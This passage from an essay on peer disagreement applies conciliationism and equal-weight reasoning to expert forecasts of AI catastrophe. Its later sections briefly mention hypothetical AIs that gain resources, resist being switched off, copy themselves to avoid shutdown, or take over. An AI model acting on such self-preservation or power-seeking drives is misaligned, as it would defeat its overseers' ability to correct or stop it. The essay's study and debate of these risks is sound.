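Beebe and Matheson then used factor analysis, a statistical method for inferring the traits behind a pattern of answers. Every analysis separated conciliatory answers from humility. They compare the two to depression and anxiety, which often occur together but are different conditions.

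They also tested the suspicion that people who conciliate are spineless. Steadfast answers did not correlate significantly with self-reported courage, but they correlated weakly with grit, meaning perseverance toward long-term goals (r = .16, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one).

In a second study, Beebe and Matheson paid 202 Americans to take an online survey with the same five stories. This time they asked separately whether it was OK for the person to stay just as confident and whether the person should become less confident. Participants also completed the General humility scale, the grit scale and a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, which measures traits such as willingness to consider evidence against your own beliefs. Conciliatory answers again correlated with humility, though more weakly, and also with open-mindedness. The correlation with grit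 disappeared.

Beebe and Matheson take these results to support the idea that conciliating is the intellectually virtuous response, but the support is weak. The questionnaires measure whether people describe themselves as humble, and some of the questions resemble those about the stories, so it isn't surprising that people who say they question their own opinions think others should too. The scoring is also odd, because it treats switching to the peer's answer as the most conciliatory response. Even the equal weight view doesn't require this with a single peer, so a high score may partly measure deference.

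Correlations of this kind also cannot show which response is rational. If modest people tend to doubt themselves too much, their conciliatory answers will be wrong. Beebe and Matheson note that a defender of steadfastness can agree that people should revise their beliefs in light of new evidence. None of the three scales includes a question about whether a peer's dissent counts as such evidence.

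### Should conciliationists doubt conciliationism?

Many able philosophers reject conciliationism. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, states the resulting problem as follows:

1. If acknowledged peers disagree about a claim, they should suspend judgment about it.
2. Acknowledged peers disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend judgment about conciliationism.

This doesn't show that conciliationism is false, since a view can be true even when nobody has good enough reason to believe it. The trouble gets worse when doubt about conciliationism affects other beliefs. In an example from Weatherson, a baseball fan has a credence of 0.7 that a star player will be fit for tonight's game, which is what the evidence supports, and his friend has a credence of 0.3. The fan accepts the equal weight view and moves to 0.5. He then finds that his peers are split over the equal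 weight view, so his credence in that view also falls to 0.5. It seems he should now compromise between 0.5, which is right if the equal weight view is true, and 0.7, which is right if he should have ignored his friend, and so move to 0.6. But the equal weight view required 0.5, so applying it to the dispute over the view itself has led him to violate it.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, describes a similar problem about confidence in conciliationism itself. Connie has a credence of 0.99 in conciliationism, and Steadman, whom she considers her equal, is just as sure of steadfastness. After they talk, her credence drops to about 0.5. But now she thinks there's an even chance that she should have ignored him, so she raises it to about 0.75. That makes conciliationism look likely again, so she lowers it to about 0.62, and so on until it settles at about two thirds. Christensen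 still finds the reasoning peculiar, because the more likely Connie thinks conciliationism is, the more reason she has to doubt it.

Elga's solution is to exempt conciliationism from itself. You should conciliate about almost everything but be certain about how to respond to disagreement. He argues that this isn't arbitrary, because any fundamental method must be dogmatic about its own correctness. Suppose your method requires you to adopt a rival method whenever you see lightning. Your method also specifies what to believe if you see lightning and then a rainbow. If the rival method recommends a different belief in that case, your method gives you two incompatible instructions.

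Christensen objects that you would reach the exempted view by the same fallible reasoning you use in the rest of philosophy. To be certain of it while people you respect reject it, you'd have to think you were unusually reliable on this one topic or had been lucky, and you have no good reason to think either. Blessenohl's *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* also rejects Elga's defence of the exemption.

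Christensen begins his defence by pointing out how much else the self-undermining objection would rule out. It applies even to his principle of Minimal Humility, because a crowd of smarter, better-informed people could reject that too. It also applies to moderate forms of steadfastness that give dissent only a little weight. You could avoid the problem by never letting evidence of your own mistakes affect your confidence, but that would allow a doctor to stay sure of her diagnosis after learning that she was severely sleep-deprived, on drugs that distort judgment, and at odds with many sober colleagues.

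Christensen concludes that you sometimes can't meet every ideal of rationality at once. A conciliationist whose peers reject conciliationism should lose confidence in it but keep conciliating. She responds properly to evidence of her own mistakes, but she is following a rule she doubts. Christensen told Marshall in an interview for 3:16 that dissent had made him significantly less confident of conciliationism, though he suspected he was still a bit more confident than it allows.

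This is uncomfortably close to what Julia does when she keeps a belief without any view on whether it's reasonable. Hazlett could ask why Christensen is allowed to tolerate such a mismatch and Julia isn't. Christensen could answer that Julia can avoid the mismatch by suspending judgment about God, whereas the conciliationist falls short of some ideal whatever she does.

Dixon thinks no defence of conciliationism is likely to work. Any defence will almost certainly have premises that some philosophers dispute, so conciliationists will have to suspend judgment about them. Dixon raises the same objection to attempts to live with the problem. Fleisher, for example, suggests that philosophers can endorse conciliationism without believing it, much as scientists pursue promising theories that they can't yet rationally believe. Dixon replies that philosophers also disagree about whether that is rational.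 Since they rarely reach consensus on anything important, he expects the problem to be permanent and concludes that we should believe conciliationism is probably false.

*More Hope for Conciliationism* answers Dixon by switching from belief to credence. If most of your peers favour a view and only a few strongly reject it, you can conciliate with all of them and still be fairly confident. If eight people have a credence of 0.9 and two have a credence of 0.1, the average is 0.74. Conciliationism therefore doesn't have to undermine itself, but this doesn't show that most philosophers who work on disagreement favour it, and Dixon had already argued that such convenient cases are probably rare.

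The weakest part of Dixon's argument is the step from "we will probably never be justified in believing this" to "we should believe that it's false". Nobody will ever be justified in believing that the number of grains of sand on Bondi Beach at noon yesterday was even, or that it was odd, but one of those claims is true. Dixon could avoid this counterexample by restricting his principle to philosophical theories. But a conciliationist's peers also disagree about whether conciliationism is false, so by her own standards she has no more right to disbelieve it than to believe it. If her peers are evenly split, she should be undecided.

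## What should you believe about AI risk when the experts disagree?

Forecasts of catastrophe from AI are a hard test for these views, because well-informed people give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why. Eleven were safety researchers and generalists who knew the field and were worried about AI. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median was 25% among the concerned and 0.10% among the sceptics.

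The participants then spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. By the end, the median forecast was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics.

The exercise was close to the full discussion between peers that Feldman's argument assumes, and it left the two sides almost as far apart as before. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six gave policy responses to AI as their reason, and they might have made the same change without meeting any sceptics. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

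The Forecasting Research Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their medians don't show what most experts think. Its larger 2022 tournament had 169 forecasters. Hadshar reports that the median expert in that tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The most recent figures come from a panel the institute questioned in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

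| Forecasters | What AI causes by 2100 | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 20% |
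| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of humanity | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Two experts can agree about the danger in each scenario and still give different overall estimates because they disagree about the pace. Superforecasters do expect AI to cause serious harm. In 2026, their median estimate was a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts.

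### What do the two sides disagree about?

The 2023 groups agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

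The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals on most continents died out after humans arrived, and feared that humans would fare no better against a more intelligent rival. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics thought there was a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned group thought there was a 40% chance.

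Some people who worry about AI risk accept part of the sceptics' complaint. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence concedes that the arguments about superintelligence are speculative, but points out that Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of global warming was speculative too. The author fears that science may move too slowly to prevent a disaster, though researchers might still agree in time to set serious technical standards.

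On the sceptical side, some of the 2026 panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three common sceptical arguments, including the similar "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Another is that talk of extinction is a distraction. That argument is about where to direct attention, so even if it's right, it gives no reason to think extinction is less likely.

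### Are they peers?

They don't share all their evidence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and stopping people from switching them off. Only 21% said they knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The survey's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results don't support that.)

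The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. The others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated (r = −.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

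That may be true of some engineers, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. And it can't explain the 2023 sceptics, who read the case for concern, summarised it well and stayed near 0.1%. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew slightly less than their colleagues about standard machine learning. All these percentages are rough, since only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

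On Elga's definition, people with different evidence can be peers if they are equally likely to be right, so their track records would help show whether they are peers. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For instance, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

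But across all the topics, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. People who did well on the short-run questions also didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks than others.

The results on the AI questions give some reason to distrust the assumption that AI will change the world slowly, but they aren't enough reason to side with the experts on extinction. Predicting how fast AI improves is different from predicting that it will kill everyone, and the 2023 groups disagreed about the second while agreeing that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics' general record isn't decisive either. A simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a rule can score well and still miss an unprecedented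 event.

Christensen's Independence principle makes the comparison harder still. Sceptics may think concerned people are unreliable because they trust long chains of argument, and concerned people may think sceptics are unreliable because they rely on past trends. Both judgments are part of the dispute, so neither side may use them to dismiss the other. Unlike Elga's Ann and Beth, the two sides have forecasting records to compare, but these give neither a clear advantage. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which examines arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, finds that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals, so future events may help settle them.

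### How many opinions are there really?

A hundred experts who agree may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent judgments, as Kelly noted about philosophers who trained at the same university. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI risk, gives an example from his own career. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a long technical justification. He now wishes he had said he worked on it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments about AI risk, was working on it. He suspects the apparent consensus that human-level AI is less than a decade away comes partly from people repeating each other.

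Averaging experts' opinions improves accuracy less when their errors are correlated. By a standard formula, if n people's errors all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a hundred experts is as accurate as that of about nine such people, and with a correlation of 0.5, about two. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI experts, but the sceptics share habits of thought too.

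Self-selection also affects both sides. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to become safety researchers, which helps explain why safety researchers find them convincing. Incentives may matter too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project argues that safety researchers have a motive to believe in the danger, because if they're right they are some of the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting to a risk of 2% or 3%. That's a fair reason to give safety researchers' views somewhat less weight, but people who build AI for a living have a motive to play down the danger.

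### Where is halfway?

Suppose you decide that the two camps are peers and want to split the difference. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. But you could also average the odds, by multiplying them together and taking the square root (the geometric mean). A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%

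The ordinary average makes sense if you think only one camp has read the evidence correctly and the two are equally likely to be right. This is close to how Elga treats the horse race. The geometric mean makes more sense if you think both camps have misread the same evidence and each camp's estimate could be too high or too low by some multiple.

Both methods can give strange results. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be 10%, so their extra confidence would make almost no difference. The geometric mean would drop to 0.05%, and a forecast of zero from the sceptics would make it zero, however worried everyone else was. This could easily matter in practice, because the sceptics' first forecasts ranged from 3% down to one in a billion. The equal weight view alone doesn't settle whether the answer is 10% or 1.7%.

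### Humility can raise an estimate

Predicting the end of humanity can sound arrogant, so it's easy to assume that a humble person would side with the sceptics. But an estimate of 0.12% is also very confident. Suppose a sceptic admits a one-in-twenty chance that the concerned group has judged the evidence correctly and that 20% is the right figure. Her estimate should then be:

0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

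That is about nine times her original figure. If a concerned person makes the same allowance for the sceptics, his estimate falls only from 20% to 19%. It would fall to 10% only if he gave the sceptics' view as much weight as his own, as the equal weight view requires.

A sceptic could object that this would let any group of alarmists frighten her. If she allowed a 1% risk for each of a hundred unrelated predictions of disaster, she'd have to think at least one would probably come true. She's right not to make the same allowance for everyone. She needs evidence of a group's reliability that doesn't depend on whether she finds its conclusion absurd. She has such evidence for the experts in the 2022 tournament, who were as accurate as the superforecasters overall and more accurate on AI progress.

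Some of the 2023 sceptics didn't find their low estimates reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### What does each view advise?

Elga, Christensen and Kelly developed their views with sums, horse races and philosophical disputes in mind, so applying them to AI forecasts takes some extrapolation. On the equal weight view, a participant who regards the other camp as peers should move to between about 1.7% and 10%, depending on the method of averaging. If she has independent reason to think the concerned group is twice as likely to be right, she should weight the ordinary average accordingly, which gives about 13%.

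On Kelly's total evidence view, she should also ask what the original evidence supports. The concerned camp should end up below the midpoint if the comparison with extinct mammals is weak, and the sceptics should end up above it if they have underestimated how different AI is from earlier technologies. But 22 people spent weeks on these questions and couldn't agree, so in practice Kelly's view offers them little guidance beyond moving toward the middle.

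A defender of steadfastness could let a participant keep her estimate if she has assessed the evidence properly and it supports her figure. Defending both camps at once is much harder. Kelly argued that two people could reasonably hold different credences on the same evidence, but the credences in his example differed only slightly, whereas here one estimate is more than 160 times the other.

### Should you just defer?

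Most people don't have an estimate of AI risk worth defending, so they have to decide whom to trust. Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody can become an expert on more than a few of the questions that affect them. Pooling opinions works fairly well. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That result comes from short-run questions, but it is a reason to prefer a broad panel to a favourite thinker.

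Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the opposite advice in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They say that disagreement this deep is a sign of an immature field and should worry us. If physicists were producing ever larger explosions while still arguing about how their bombs worked, nobody would find their disagreement comforting. They tell readers to assess the arguments for themselves.

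They're right that disagreement among experts doesn't make a technology safe. But if the field is too immature for its experts to agree, that's also a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster, including theirs. A reader who spends a weekend assessing the arguments alone is unlikely to do better than the participants who discussed them for two months.

Another dispute concerns how far to trust Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 forum post, Ben Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky has a history of dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that people shouldn't give his estimates more weight than those of other established researchers. Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked his examples. Richard Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, while people who never make big claims won't have made big mistakes. Ngo thinks deference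 is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, rather than for estimating exactly how likely they are. Garfinkel answered that people also need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

Someone who saw a possible danger early may be a good guide to which arguments deserve attention but a poor judge of how likely the danger is.

Ngo also distinguishes a person's own reading of the arguments from their credence after taking other people's opinions into account. If experts report only the second, newcomers may defer to people who are themselves deferring, and count the same opinion several times. Benson-Tilsen proposes that people say openly when they're deferring. The researcher Wei Dai objects that people who were going to spend their careers on AI risk should have worked out their own views on strategy instead of deferring. That seems fair for specialists, though everyone else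 will still have to defer.

### Working on a danger you think unlikely

Conciliation might seem bad for research, because if everyone moves to the same middling estimate, nobody may be left to develop an unpopular idea far enough to test it. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, argue that conciliation suits short disputes that no further evidence will settle, such as whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover. When research will continue, holding firm may be better, because it keeps scientists from agreeing too early on something false. For example, if two teams disagree about the cause of a rare disease, it may be best for each to pursue its own hypothesis until more evidence comes in.

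The same reasoning applies to AI, though Cocchiaro and Trpin don't discuss it. Safety researchers can keep testing whether AIs resist shutdown, and sceptics can keep looking for reasons a takeover would fail. Neither group needs an extreme credence to do this. Scientists often pursue a hypothesis they think is probably false, because it would be important if true and they can test it. A researcher who thinks there's only a 2% chance of catastrophe can still reasonably spend her career trying to prevent it.

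The 2023 participants looked for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Researchers can keep working while they wait for better evidence, but a government that has to decide now whether to restrict an AI system needs an estimate to act on.
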